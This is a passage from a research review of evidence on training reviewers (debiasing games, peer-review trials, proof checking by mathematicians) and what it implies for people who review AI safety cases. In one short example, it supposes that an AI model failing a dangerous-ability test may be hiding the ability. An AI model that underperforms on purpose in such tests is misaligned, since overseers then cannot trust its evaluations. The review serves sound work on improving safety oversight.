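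The students' written reasons do not clearly show whether training helped them find the flaw in the argument for racing. Trained students gave fewer reasons for racing than untrained students (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more reasons against it (1.23, compared with 1.08). Sellier and colleagues add in a footnote that trained students paid no more attention to temperature, on which the right answer depends. It seems more likely that training made students less enthusiastic about racing than that it helped them find the flaw. But students may have thought of their reasons after deciding, and the temperature score was crude, because a student could earn full marks by using temperature to argue for racing.

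Sellier and colleagues considered whether the game had only made the students more cautious. They thought it had not, because the students' confidence in their answers did not explain the effect. But a cautious student can be very confident about withdrawing, so confidence is a poor measure of caution. A second version of the case, in which the engine ran safely in the cold, would have been a much better test.

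### Professional risk analysts

In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (2025), Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues tested people whose work is closer to safety review. At a conference in 2022, 71 national risk analysts from an unnamed European country took part, more than half of the country's total. They had just finished the government's five-yearly assessment of national risks. The comparison group was 118 master's students on risk-related courses.

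The training took about 40 minutes. A lecturer read a 15-minute script about biases, and then everyone worked through the racing case together, this time as a lesson. Before and after the training, participants filled in questionnaires with card puzzles and problems like the one about the cake. Some questions concerned national risks such as floods and terrorism, and others were unrelated to those risks.

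Fifty-six analysts and 116 students completed both questionnaires. Both groups showed less confirmation bias after the training, by similar amounts. The analysts were less biased than the students from the start, even on questions outside their field, which Heerma van Voss and colleagues had not expected. After the training, analysts still gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions on average, and students to more than 45%.

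Heerma van Voss and colleagues trained everyone in their study, so they could not measure how much people would have improved just by doing similar puzzles twice. They gave the two halves of each group the two versions of the questionnaire in opposite orders, so an easier second version can't explain the gain, but practice could. People also answered the second questionnaire straight after a session on the bias it measured, which is the kind of prompting that Kahneman and others thought such training depends on. The researchers scored people on short puzzles and did not check whether the analysts' next risk assessment was any better.

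The analysts were as likely as the students to think themselves less biased than the average person, a tendency called the bias blind spot, and the training reduced it only a little. In both groups, people's opinion of their own bias was unrelated to how much confirmation bias they showed. Nearly half of the analysts already knew about cognitive biases, but people with this knowledge didn't start with significantly better scores. A regulator therefore can't find unbiased reviewers by asking people how biased they are or by checking whether they know about cognitive biases.

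### Structured analytic techniques

Intelligence agencies also train analysts in set procedures called structured analytic techniques. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer described in a book the CIA published in 1999. The analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, then marks in a grid which evidence is inconsistent with which explanations. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. The method is meant to counter confirmation bias, and a reviewer could easily use it on a safety case.

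The method has a poor record in experiments. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the method with untrained analysts from the same cohort. Both groups judged the probability of several hypotheses. The trained analysts were better at assessing how useful each piece of information was. But their probability estimates were slightly less accurate than those of the untrained analysts, and they were also less coherent, meaning they broke the rules of probability more (for example, by not adding up to 100%). In a 2019 experiment, Martha Whitesmith found that the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence.

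One possible reason is that the method gives little weight to supporting evidence. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* that it can therefore depart from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. This happens, for instance, when some explanations were much more likely than others to begin with.

Suppose an AI model fails a test of a dangerous ability. The model may lack the ability, it may be hiding the ability, or the test may be broken. The grid does not separate these explanations because the failure is consistent with all three. If the test was broken in two of its last five uses, a reviewer should take the third explanation very seriously, but the grid does not require this.

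Dhami and colleagues find the method's popularity surprising, given how little anyone had tested it. The American government included it in a 2009 primer on analysis, and Britain's Ministry of Defence put it in a handbook called *Quick Wins for Busy Analysts*. Putting numbers on hypotheses is a different task from finding the flaw in a written argument, so the method might still help safety reviewers. But an organisation should test a procedure like this before requiring it, because a sensible idea for reducing bias can leave people's judgement no better or slightly worse.

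### Better judgement or more suspicion?

The racing case left open whether training improves people's judgement or only makes them warier. Misinformation researchers have studied this question much more thoroughly. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's finding that *Bad News* and a similar game raised only suspicion shows how much a control group matters. Players' discrimination improved by a statistically significant 0.17 standard deviations between the first test and the second, but people who had played Tetris or done nothing also improved, by 0.09. The difference of 0.08 was not significant, while players' suspicion rose by 0.41 more than that of the control groups.

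The games could still be useful, since a rough calculation from the same figures puts their true benefit for discrimination anywhere from slightly negative to almost 0.4. But the result means that a significant gain in a study without a control group, like the one with the risk analysts, is weak evidence that the training caused the gain.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also explain how earlier researchers could have mistaken suspicion for judgement. A lower threshold for rejecting headlines can reduce trust in fake ones much more than trust in true ones, and those researchers had taken this pattern as a sign of better judgement. Suppose people reject 50% of fake headlines and 2% of true ones. If they become stricter by half a standard deviation, they will reject 69% of the fake ones and 7% of the true ones, increases of 19 and 5 points. But d′, which measures how well they tell fake headlines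 from true ones, is about 2 in both cases.

When researchers measured eyewitnesses' ability to tell the guilty from the innocent separately from their willingness to pick someone, they found that witnesses do better when police show them everyone in a line-up together. Researchers had long believed that showing people one at a time worked better, because of the same confusion. The psychologists Evan Heit and Caren Rotello have argued that belief bias is also a matter of threshold. They think a believable conclusion makes people more willing to accept any argument for it, valid or invalid, but no worse at telling the two apart.

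Supporters of the games have replied with the larger analysis by Simchon and colleagues, which found that training made people better at telling true news from false without making them more suspicious overall. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford praises the analysis for its open data and methods and says it made him more inclined to believe in the training. His main reservation is that all 33 experiments came from the proponents' own extended research group. If the group tended to use fake headlines with clear but unrealistic giveaways, people could learn to spot those without getting better at judging real-world news. Pooling more of the same experiments would not remove that flaw.

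*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint that pools data on 30,530 people from 30 experiments, is similar in size to the previous analysis but contradicts it. Both this kind of game or video and ordinary media literacy training made people more sceptical overall but no better at telling true information from false. A randomised trial from 2026, *Effectiveness of an online vaccine misinformation game for Arabic-speaking Australians*, also found no clinically significant difference between people who played a game about vaccine myths and people who watched an unrelated video about climate change. An earlier evaluation of versions of the game for Uganda and Kenya had found modest improvements, but it only compared players before and after playing.

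The harm from extra suspicion depends on how trusting people already were. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles with 194,438 participants and found that people already tell true news from false fairly well, and that when they err, they more often doubt true news than believe false news. Making them even warier could easily do more harm than good. Safety reviewers may instead be too trusting, especially if they work for the developer. Because a flawed safety case can also do far more damage than a fake headline, some extra suspicion might be worthwhile for them.

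Seabrooke and colleagues suggest several reasons why *Bad News* might not improve people's ability to tell true news from false. It teaches them to spot false news but gives little guidance on recognising true news. Some of the warning signs it teaches, such as polarising language, also occur in reputable newspapers. And it relies on explicit rules, although people seem to judge headlines largely by intuition. They might train that intuition better by seeing many examples and learning each time whether they were right.

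A course that teaches safety reviewers about fallacies or biases could have the same problems. If reviewers see only flawed safety cases, they may learn to find fault with everything. They would probably learn more from a mixture of sound and flawed cases, with feedback on each verdict.

There is little evidence so far that feedback helps. Seabrooke and colleagues describe an experiment with 2,558 people in which those who did feedback exercises after the game improved their discrimination by 0.06 standard deviations, while those who only played did not improve significantly. Suspicion also rose less in the feedback group (0.16, compared with 0.35). Both differences favor feedback, but an improvement of 0.06 is tiny. In the preprint's pooled data, feedback made no significant difference.

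Paying people for correct answers did improve discrimination in the preprint, without making them more suspicious. People may therefore have had some ability that they weren't bothering to use. Morewedge and colleagues caution that rewards can make bias worse when people don't know how to correct it. Paying safety reviewers this way would also require knowing which of their verdicts were correct, which is possible for cases with seeded errors but seldom for real ones.

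## What do peer reviewers miss, and does training help them?

Before publishing a paper, scientific journals usually send it to peer reviewers, researchers who list its faults and recommend accepting or rejecting it. Peer review is a lot like reviewing a safety case. Reviewers read a long technical argument by someone who wants it accepted, nobody tells them which claims to doubt, and they seldom see the raw data. Medical journals have also tested reviewer training in randomised trials, and in one, the researchers used seeded errors to count what reviewers missed.

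### The BMJ trial

That trial took place at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published papers, removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and put nine major and five minor errors into each. They chose papers reporting randomised trials of ways to organise clinical work, such as medical records, so that reviewers from any field of medicine could judge them.

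The researchers randomly assigned 607 of the journal's reviewers (609 in their first report) to three groups. Everyone reviewed the first paper before any training. One group then attended a full-day workshop on what the editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. Another group received a package based on the same materials to work through at home, and the third group received nothing. The reviewers got the second paper two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

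*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. The table shows the later results.

| | Major errors found, second paper | Major errors found, third paper | Recommended rejecting the second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
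| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |

In the second paper, trained reviewers found on average almost one more error than untrained reviewers, but still missed about two-thirds of the errors. In the third paper, they found about half an error more. This difference was no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for first-paper scores and the number of comparisons, and they concluded that the benefit was no longer apparent.

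That may be too pessimistic. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), by Cochrane, an organisation that pools health research, describes the trial's result as a slight improvement, with trained reviewers finding 3.25 errors and untrained ones 2.7. These figures match the results for the third paper, with the two trained groups combined. Cochrane calculates that the true difference is probably between 0.2 and 0.9 errors. The trained reviewers' scores also didn't fall from the second paper to the third. The gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers' scores rose faster. The untrained reviewers may have learned from practice, or the third paper may have been easier and the trained reviewers may have forgotten some of their training.

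An effect of one error, or half of one, is not tiny compared with other kinds of training. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishers, reports a standard deviation of 1.9 errors on the first paper. If the spread was similar later, the gain was about half a standard deviation at first and 0.3 afterwards. The average critical thinking course also achieved 0.3 in true experiments, and it takes far longer than a day. But reviewers differed from one another much more than training changed them, so choosing the right reviewers could matter more than training them. A reviewer one standard deviation above the average found four or five errors, and a reviewer one standard deviation below it found fewer than one.

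The editors also scored each review's quality from 1 to 5, without knowing which group it came from. On the second paper, the self-taught group averaged 2.85 and the untrained group 2.56. This difference of 0.29 is below 0.4, which Schroter and colleagues had set beforehand as the smallest difference that would matter to an editor. On the third paper, the groups did not differ significantly. Most of the trained reviewers had expected their reviews to improve (81% of those asked after the workshop and 82% of those who got the package), so an organisation can't judge reviewer training by asking the people who took it.

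Many reviewers dropped out, and only 418 remained for the analysis of the third paper. Those who left after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who stayed. Schroter and colleagues suspect that some people who never used the self-taught package also didn't send in a second review. If so, the results make the package look a little more effective than it was.

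### What the reviewers missed

In all three papers, reviewers found biased randomisation, a flaw in how the researchers had assigned people to treatments, more often than any other error. Checking randomisation is standard when reviewing a medical trial, and a flaw there undermines the trial's results, yet many reviewers missed it. Over 60% of reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection. Reviewers were especially poor at spotting errors related to the study's context, and Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to assume that reviewers will detect most major errors.

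Safety arguments often rely on evidence from conditions that differ from those in which the system will be used. The developer tested the coding assistant without internet access, for example, but customers would get a version with it. The test report can still look sound, so a reviewer who only checks how the developer ran the test will miss the problem.

Teaching may also work better for small, visible flaws than for large ones. *Student Ability to Identify Errors in Texts* (Weiler, 2024) tested undergraduates at the beginning and end of a one-semester English writing course that trained them in peer review. They got better at finding surface errors in sample texts and marked correct passages as wrong much less often, so they had become better at telling errors from correct text. But they did not get better at finding problems with content, organisation or cohesion. These were language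 students judging prose, so the result may not apply to engineers judging evidence. Still, a safety reviewer who learned only to catch wrong figures and missing references would have a similar weakness.

Counting seeded errors can make reviewers look worse than they are. In another *BMJ* experiment, the editor sent 300 reviewers a paper with eight planted errors, and nobody found more than five. One of them, Trisha Greenhalgh, wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that the paper had several fatal flaws. She had listed three, offered to look for more, and never heard back. Greenhalgh argued that many reviewers would "hole the paper below the waterline" and return to their day job.

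Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped early, once they had found enough to reject the paper. That cannot explain all the misses, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, and they found fewer errors than those who recommended it. An incomplete list of flaws can also matter more for a safety case than for a paper. An editor who gets three fatal flaws can reject the paper, but a developer who wants to release a system will repair the three and send the safety case back. If the reviewer stopped looking after three, the second version may pass with a fourth still in it.

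### Better reviewers or stricter ones?

Trained reviewers recommended rejection more often, and the difference lasted. On the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group recommended it, compared with 74% of the untrained group. Rejection was the right recommendation because Schroter and colleagues had made all three papers flawed enough to deserve it.

The trial also cannot show whether training improved reviewers' judgement, because it included no sound papers and so could not measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them. Training may have only lowered reviewers' threshold for rejecting any paper. If that alone raised rejections of the second paper from 76% to 92%, and untrained reviewers wrongly reject 20% of sound papers, trained reviewers would wrongly reject about 44%.

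The error counts are some evidence that training did more than this, since trained reviewers named more of the actual flaws. But a lower threshold for reporting problems can also raise that number. A reviewer who notices something odd about the randomisation might normally leave it out, but write it down after a day of hearing about bad randomisation. That reviewer would presumably also write down more mistaken complaints, and the researchers did not report how many there were.

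Reviewers' strictness can change without training. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled trials in which journals told some reviewers that their names would be revealed. These reviewers wrote slightly better reviews but were less willing to recommend rejection. Their odds of doing so were 0.56 times those of anonymous reviewers, so if half of anonymous reviewers would recommend rejecting a paper, only about 36% of named ones would. Someone who has to sign a public verdict on a large AI developer's safety case might feel the same reluctance.

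One study of trained reviewers did count false alarms. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues, in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial, and gave each one a manuscript that a journal had already reviewed. Their only task was to look for nine kinds of inadequate reporting. Eight were insufficient detail about matters such as blinding and harms to patients, and the ninth was a switch of the trial's main outcome from the one registered.

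First they took an online course, where they practised on extracts from published trials and got an explanation after each answer. Then they used an online tool that broke each item into yes-or-no questions. Pairs of experienced reviewers worked out the correct answers separately. For comparison, the researchers searched the journals' original reviews of the same manuscripts for the same complaints.

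| | Junior researchers with training and tool | Journals' usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate items caught, of 421 | 352 (84%) | 80 (19%) |
| Adequate items wrongly flagged, of 650 | 241 (37%) | 131 (20%) |
| d′ | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The junior researchers were stricter, but they were also much better at telling adequate items from inadequate ones. The comparison is unfair to the usual reviewers, because nobody had asked them to check these items and they had the rest of the paper to judge as well. Their d′ of zero is therefore weak evidence of what they could have done. The study also can't separate the effect of the course from that of the tool.

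Results for single items show how a checklist can go wrong. When checking whether a trial was properly registered, the junior researchers caught 89% of the inadequate manuscripts and wrongly flagged 5% of the adequate ones. When checking the reporting of harms, they caught 97% of the inadequate manuscripts but also wrongly flagged 92% of the adequate ones. The tool counted an item as incomplete if any detail was missing, while the experienced reviewers objected only if the gap would be a real obstacle to someone using the trial's results. A checklist for safety cases could easily have the same fault.

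All nine items also concern whether information is present and matches the register. A developer could report every test in full and still draw a conclusion that the tests do not support.

### Mentors, reminders and extra reviewers

Cochrane found ten randomised trials of reviewer training, eight with journal reviewers and two with grant reviewers. Overall, it concluded that training may lead to "little or no improvement". It had little confidence in most of the evidence, because most of the trials were small and left out important information. Only the *BMJ* trial contributed to its estimate of the effect on error detection.

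| What the trials tested | Result | Certainty, according to Cochrane |
|---|---|---|
| Training, measured by errors found | Slight improvement | Low |
| Training, measured by ratings of review quality | Little or no effect | Low |
| Emails reminding reviewers of checklist items | Little or no effect on how complete the papers were | Moderate |
| Individual feedback on scoring | Little or no effect on agreement between reviewers | Low |
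| A video course | Little or no effect on agreement between reviewers | Very low |

The result for reminders is the firmest of these. In two trials with 421 manuscripts, editors emailed reviewers to ask them to check the items on a reporting checklist. The share of items that authors reported adequately rose by 2 percentage points, and the true effect probably lies between a fall of 2 points and a rise of 6. This is consistent with the results of Chauvin and colleagues, because their junior researchers had to answer a question about every item, whereas a busy reviewer can ignore an email. The two trials also measured the papers, not the reviews, so reviewers may have asked for missing details that authors never added.

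The video course has had better results than the table suggests. *Grant Peer Review* (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015) found that a short training video made public health professors' scores more accurate and more consistent. Cochrane's very uncertain verdict is based on a single study of 75 grant reviewers, evidently this one. The professors scored short descriptions that were based on the official rating scale, and a score was accurate if it matched the number the scale assigns to that description. Such training could help a regulator whose reviewers disagree about what counts as a serious concern, but it would not help the reviewers find serious concerns.

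Mentoring sounds more promising than a video or a one-day course, because a new reviewer gets advice about a real paper. Houry, Green and Callaham tested it over four years at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (2012). They offered randomly chosen new reviewers a mentor, who was one of the journal's best reviewers. For each of the newcomer's first three reviews, the mentor reviewed the same manuscript and the two were supposed to discuss it by email or telephone. Editors rated the reviews from 1 to 5, as usual. The 24 mentored reviewers averaged 3.5, and the 22 without mentors averaged 3.4.

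The trial may have missed a benefit, although Houry and colleagues think it was large enough to make that unlikely. Their calculation allows for anything from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.6, and at the *BMJ* a difference of 0.4 was enough to matter to an editor. The mentoring was also limited. Newcomers contacted their mentors an average of 2.6 times across three reviews, the mentors had no training in mentoring, and nobody checked what they talked about. The trial shows that a journal can't get much from pairing newcomers with untrained, unsupervised mentors, but it is weak evidence against intensive coaching.

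Adding another reviewer has a better record than training the existing one. Bruce and colleagues pooled two trials at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica* and found that adding a statistician as a reviewer improved papers by 0.58 standard deviations. The trials analysed only about a hundred manuscripts in total, and they measured how well the final paper described the research, not whether reviewers caught false conclusions.

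A rough calculation from the *BMJ* trial supports this. Untrained reviewers found, on average, 2.13 of the nine errors in the second paper, or 24%. If two of them worked independently and every error were equally hard to find, they would find about 3.8 between them. Both would tend to find the easy errors, so the real figure would be lower, perhaps 3.5, compared with an average of 3.14 for one reviewer with the self-taught package. But adding reviewers of the same kind will not help much with errors that almost all of them overlook, such as the errors of context, though a specialist who knows to look for those errors might help.

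### Was the training too short?

Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that a day's workshop is little preparation for such a difficult job, and suggest testing something between a workshop and a year-long postgraduate course. They cite earlier research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. People who choose such training may already have been better reviewers, but the idea that longer training helps fits Lehman and colleagues' finding that two years of graduate study in psychology or medicine improved students' reasoning about evidence.

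Other short courses have also failed. *Effect of attendance at a training session on peer reviewer quality* describes a four-hour workshop for experienced reviewers that changed neither the quality of their reviews nor how readily they recommended acceptance. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* offers a gloomier explanation than the courses being too short, which is that it may be too late to teach researchers by the time they start reviewing.

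The best recent evidence on longer training comes from Peerspectives, a course of about 18 weeks for doctoral students in Berlin. It has 12 hours of lectures and 12 hours of workshops, plus homework. In the workshops, groups of four or five students and an experienced editor write reviews of papers that the *BMJ* is considering. In *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality*, Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues (2026) asked students to review one paper alone before the course and another afterwards. Two *BMJ* editors scored each review without knowing whether the student wrote it before or after the course.

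The average score of the 78 students rose from 3.47 to 3.83 out of 5. Forty-six improved, 18 stayed the same and 14 got worse. Rohmann and colleagues call the gain editorially significant, though the average rise of 0.36 is slightly under their standard of 0.4 (the median rose by 0.5). The students still did not match the *BMJ*'s regular reviewers. The handling editor gave the regular reviewers the top score 30% of the time, compared with 6% for the students.

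The study had no control group, because the students were taking the course for credit. Rohmann and colleagues argue that reviewing skill would hardly have changed in four and a half months without the course, and note that students with more reviewing experience did not start with better scores. This is reasonable, but the untrained reviewers in the *BMJ* trial improved by 0.17 points by their third review, on a similar scale. Practice on the first test paper and a semester of other doctoral work could explain part of the students' gain. Their confidence in their reviewing rose from 2.5 to 3.9 on a five-point scale, far more than their scores did.

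*A structured, journal-led peer-review mentoring program enhances peer review training* (Lyons-Warren, Aamodt and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from a programme at the journal *Neurology*, but its methods are weaker. Trainee neurologists wrote two reviews with a mentor over six months. Among the 42 who finished the tests before and after the programme, the median score rose from 26.6 to 31, on a scale from 10 to 54. But both tests used the same manuscript, and the scorers knew which reviews came from which test. Some of the clearest gains were in form, as trainees became more likely to summarise the study, write separate comments for the editor and make a formal recommendation. They also wrote more about the strengths and weaknesses of the methods, though Lyons-Warren and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures whether a review covers a subject, not whether its comments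 are correct.

Neither of these newer studies counted errors, so they cannot show whether longer training makes people much better at catching flaws or mainly teaches them to write the kind of review editors like. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* proposes longer, more structured courses, and test manuscripts to measure how accurately reviewers identify problems in methods and analysis. If some of those manuscripts were sound, and the researchers counted mistaken criticisms as well as correct ones, the test could also show whether training had made reviewers better at telling sound work from flawed work or just more critical.

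## How reliably do mathematicians check proofs, and can proof checking be taught?

A mathematician reviewing a proof has two advantages over a safety reviewer. Correctness is much more clearly defined, because every step has to follow from earlier steps and known results. The whole argument is also on the page, so the mathematician doesn't need test logs or raw data. If people can learn to catch bad arguments at all, they should be able to learn to catch flawed proofs.

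### Students and mathematicians

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight American undergraduates who were about a third of the way through a course on writing proofs. Each read four attempts by earlier students to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. Only one of the attempts is a valid proof.

One of the failed attempts proves the converse of the theorem. It assumes that n is a multiple of 3, writes n as 3m, and shows that n² is also a multiple of 3. On first reading, four of the eight students accepted it and two rejected it. One student called it the easiest of the four attempts to understand.

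The students then reread and discussed the attempts, and many changed their minds.

| | First judgement | Final judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed attempts rejected, of 24 judgements | 10 (42%) | 18 (75%) |
| Correct proof accepted, of 8 judgements | 5 (63%) | 8 (100%) |

Overall, correct judgements rose from 46% to 81%, though nobody told the students which attempts were right. Part of the rise came from a change in the rules, because students could say "unsure" at first but had to decide at the end. If they had settled their nine initial "unsure" answers by tossing a coin, about 61% of the initial judgements would have been correct. The remaining gain is still large, and the students did not simply become stricter, because all eight accepted the correct proof by the end. But the sample was tiny, and the students' own teacher interviewed them, asking and answering questions as they read.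 A reviewer working alone might gain less from a second look.

The students told Selden and Selden that they checked every step when reading a proof, and several said they tried examples, but few of them did so in the interview. They mostly caught small errors of notation and calculation. Only two students noticed that one attempted proof established the converse of the theorem, and they were the only two who had proved the theorem themselves beforehand.

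In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock (2012) gave the same four attempts and two other arguments to 18 first-year mathematics students and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University in England. A camera in the screen recorded their eye movements.

| Argument | Mathematicians who rejected it, of 12 | Students who rejected it, of 18 |
|---|---|---|
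| Multiples of 3: confused algebra | 12 | 9 |
| Multiples of 3: proves the converse | 12 | 7 |
| Multiples of 3: leaves out the main step | 7 | 14 |
| Multiples of 3: correct but poorly explained | 5 | 7 |
| The integral of 1/x | 6 | 7 |
| Infinitely many primes of a certain kind: one false claim | 12 | 10 |

Three of the arguments contain clear mistakes: the confused algebra, the converse and the false claim about primes. The mathematicians rejected these every time. The students rejected them 48% of the time, but they also rejected the correct proof 39% of the time. That gives a d′ of only about 0.2, which means they could hardly tell the correct proof from the flawed arguments.

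People become very good at catching clear mistakes in short proofs somewhere between the first year of university and a research career. Teaching may not be the reason, because students who are bad at catching mistakes seldom become mathematicians.

### The warrant check

The argument about primes shows what a careful reader has to do. Some primes, such as 5, 13 and 17, leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. The argument is supposed to prove that there are infinitely many of them. Slightly reworded, it runs:

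1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes.
2. Then we can list them all: p₁, p₂, …, pₙ.
3. Multiply them together, add 4, and call the result a.
4. Dividing a by 4 leaves remainder 1.
5. If a number leaves remainder 1, then so does at least one of its prime factors.
6. But no prime on the list divides a, because each one divides the product and none divides 4.
7. So a has no prime factor that leaves remainder 1, which contradicts step 5. There must be infinitely many such primes after all.

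A warrant is the rule that allows a reader to move from one step of a proof to the next, and writers often leave it out. Inglis and Alcock divide the reader's job into noticing that a step needs a warrant, working out what the warrant is, and deciding whether it is true.

Step 3 needs no warrant because it only names a number. The warrant for Step 4 is an unstated but true rule. If numbers each leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, their product does too, and adding 4 doesn't change the remainder. For example, 5 × 13 is 65, which is 64 + 1.

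The argument gives no reason for step 5, so the reader has to find one. A reader may wrongly assume that a number always has the same remainder as at least one of its prime factors. The number 9 is a counterexample, because it leaves remainder 1 and its only prime factor, 3, leaves remainder 3. It also shows that step 5 is false, because a would be 5 + 4 = 9 if 5 were the only prime on the list.

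The conclusion is still true, and mathematicians have other proofs of it. Step 5 also resembles the true claim that any odd number with remainder 3 has at least one prime factor with remainder 3. This holds because factors that all leave remainder 1 multiply to a number with remainder 1. A very similar proof therefore works for primes that leave remainder 3, and a reader who half-remembers it may accept step 5 without checking it. Eight of the 18 students accepted the argument.

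The eye movements suggest that mathematicians look for warrants more than students do. Both groups took about the same time, but students spent 55% of it on formulas, compared with 45% for mathematicians. Mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for students, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. In the argument about primes, mathematicians looked back at the previous line much more often when a step needed a warrant than when it did not. For students, this difference was about a third as large. This is the pattern one would expect from people checking how each line follows from the last, although eye movements don't show what people are thinking.

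Mathematicians' accounts of how they read are less reliable. In an earlier study by Keith Weber, several mathematicians said they skim a proof for its structure before checking the details. But the mathematicians at Loughborough, on average, first looked at the last line halfway through their reading time. One of them described herself as a skimmer, but her eye movements didn't match that description. These proofs were short, and mathematicians may well skim longer ones. Still, anyone designing a course for safety reviewers should watch good reviewers work as well as interview them.

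The warrant check applies naturally to safety arguments. The developer of the coding assistant argues that the assistant is no real use to a criminal because it failed every break-in exercise when working alone. The unstated rule is that a tool that can't do a whole job can't help a person with part of it. A reviewer who writes this rule down can easily see that it is false.

The last part of the check is harder outside mathematics, however. A single counterexample disproves a mathematical rule. Most rules behind safety arguments have exceptions, so a reviewer needs to know the subject well enough to judge how common and how serious those exceptions are.

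### Where mathematicians disagree

The table also shows that the mathematicians disagreed on half of the arguments. Five of the 12 rejected the proof that Selden and Selden considered correct. One complained that the writer had most of the ingredients but put them in the wrong order and did not explain them.

The mathematicians split evenly on an argument about the integral of 1/x. The usual formula for integrating a power of x doesn't work for 1/x, so the writer applied it to powers closer and closer to 1/x and found that the result approached the logarithm of x. One mathematician objected that the writer had not defined logarithms and exponentials. Another thought the argument was probably valid but had many hidden assumptions.

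In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) found that 109 mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether to accept one argument in undergraduate calculus. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Mathematicians who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. When the researchers showed those who had accepted it an objection that other mathematicians had raised, most did not change their minds.

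This last result suggests that a reviewer may not reject a flawed argument even after somebody points out the flaw. But the mathematicians may have understood the objection and thought the writer was entitled to leave the point out. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

Mathematicians disagree less about typical proofs than about unusual ones. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. They strongly agreed that the typical proofs, which used standard methods, were valid. They disagreed about one argument that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as unusual and knew colleagues might judge them differently.

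Safety reviewers share far fewer standards than mathematicians do. There is no standard method for showing that an AI system is harmless, and reviewers can reasonably differ on how much evidence is enough. So some of the disagreement between the reviewers in Greenwell and colleagues' study may have been about standards, and training people to spot more flaws would not remove that disagreement.

Mathematicians' judgements of a proof can also depend on who they think wrote it. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether the supposed author was a fellow mathematician or an undergraduate. This can be sensible, since a gap in an expert's proof is more likely to be a step the author knows how to fill. But it would be dangerous for a reviewer to give a famous laboratory's safety case the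 same benefit of the doubt.

### Teaching people to explain each step

Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (2014), tested a way to make students read more like mathematicians. The training takes 15 to 20 minutes and needs no teacher. Students read instructions to pick out the main idea in each line of a proof and explain the line using earlier lines or things they already know. They see an example of somebody doing this, then try it on a practice proof without feedback. According to Loughborough University's guide to the training booklet, it also teaches students to distinguish explaining a line from paraphrasing it or remarking on whether they understand it.

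In the first experiment, 76 mathematics students were randomly assigned either this training or a text about the history of right-angled triangles. Everyone then read a proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, a valid counterpart to the flawed argument above. They explained it aloud line by line and took a written test on it. The trained students scored 18.2 out of 28 on average and the others 14.2, a difference of 0.95 standard deviations. The trained students also gave about twice as many good explanations.

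A second experiment, with usable data from 28 students, tracked their eye movements. Training led them to look back and forth between lines more often, as the mathematicians had done. The third experiment took place in ordinary calculus lectures with 107 students, some of whom got a booklet on time management instead of the training. The gain was smaller there, at 0.41 standard deviations straight after the training, but still 0.35 on a different proof 20 days later. That is slightly more than the average gain from critical thinking courses in true experiments, and the training took only a quarter of an hour, but the tests are too different for a close comparison.

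All three experiments measured comprehension, which limits what safety reviewers can learn from them. The tests asked, for example, why a line follows from earlier ones or what the main idea of the proof is. They did not ask whether a proof was valid, so they did not measure how many invalid proofs the students could catch.

Hodds and colleagues suggest that students miss errors they could catch because they don't read thoroughly enough. If so, the training should also help them catch errors. The improvement in Selden and Selden's interviews also suggests that it would. But someone who has learned to find an explanation for every line may invent one for a false line. In the first experiment, the trained students gave more correct explanations, but the number of false ones did not differ significantly. A reviewer needs the third part of the warrant check, deciding whether the rule is true,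 at least as much as the second. Testing students on a mixture of valid and invalid proofs would show whether self-explanation training improves this judgement.

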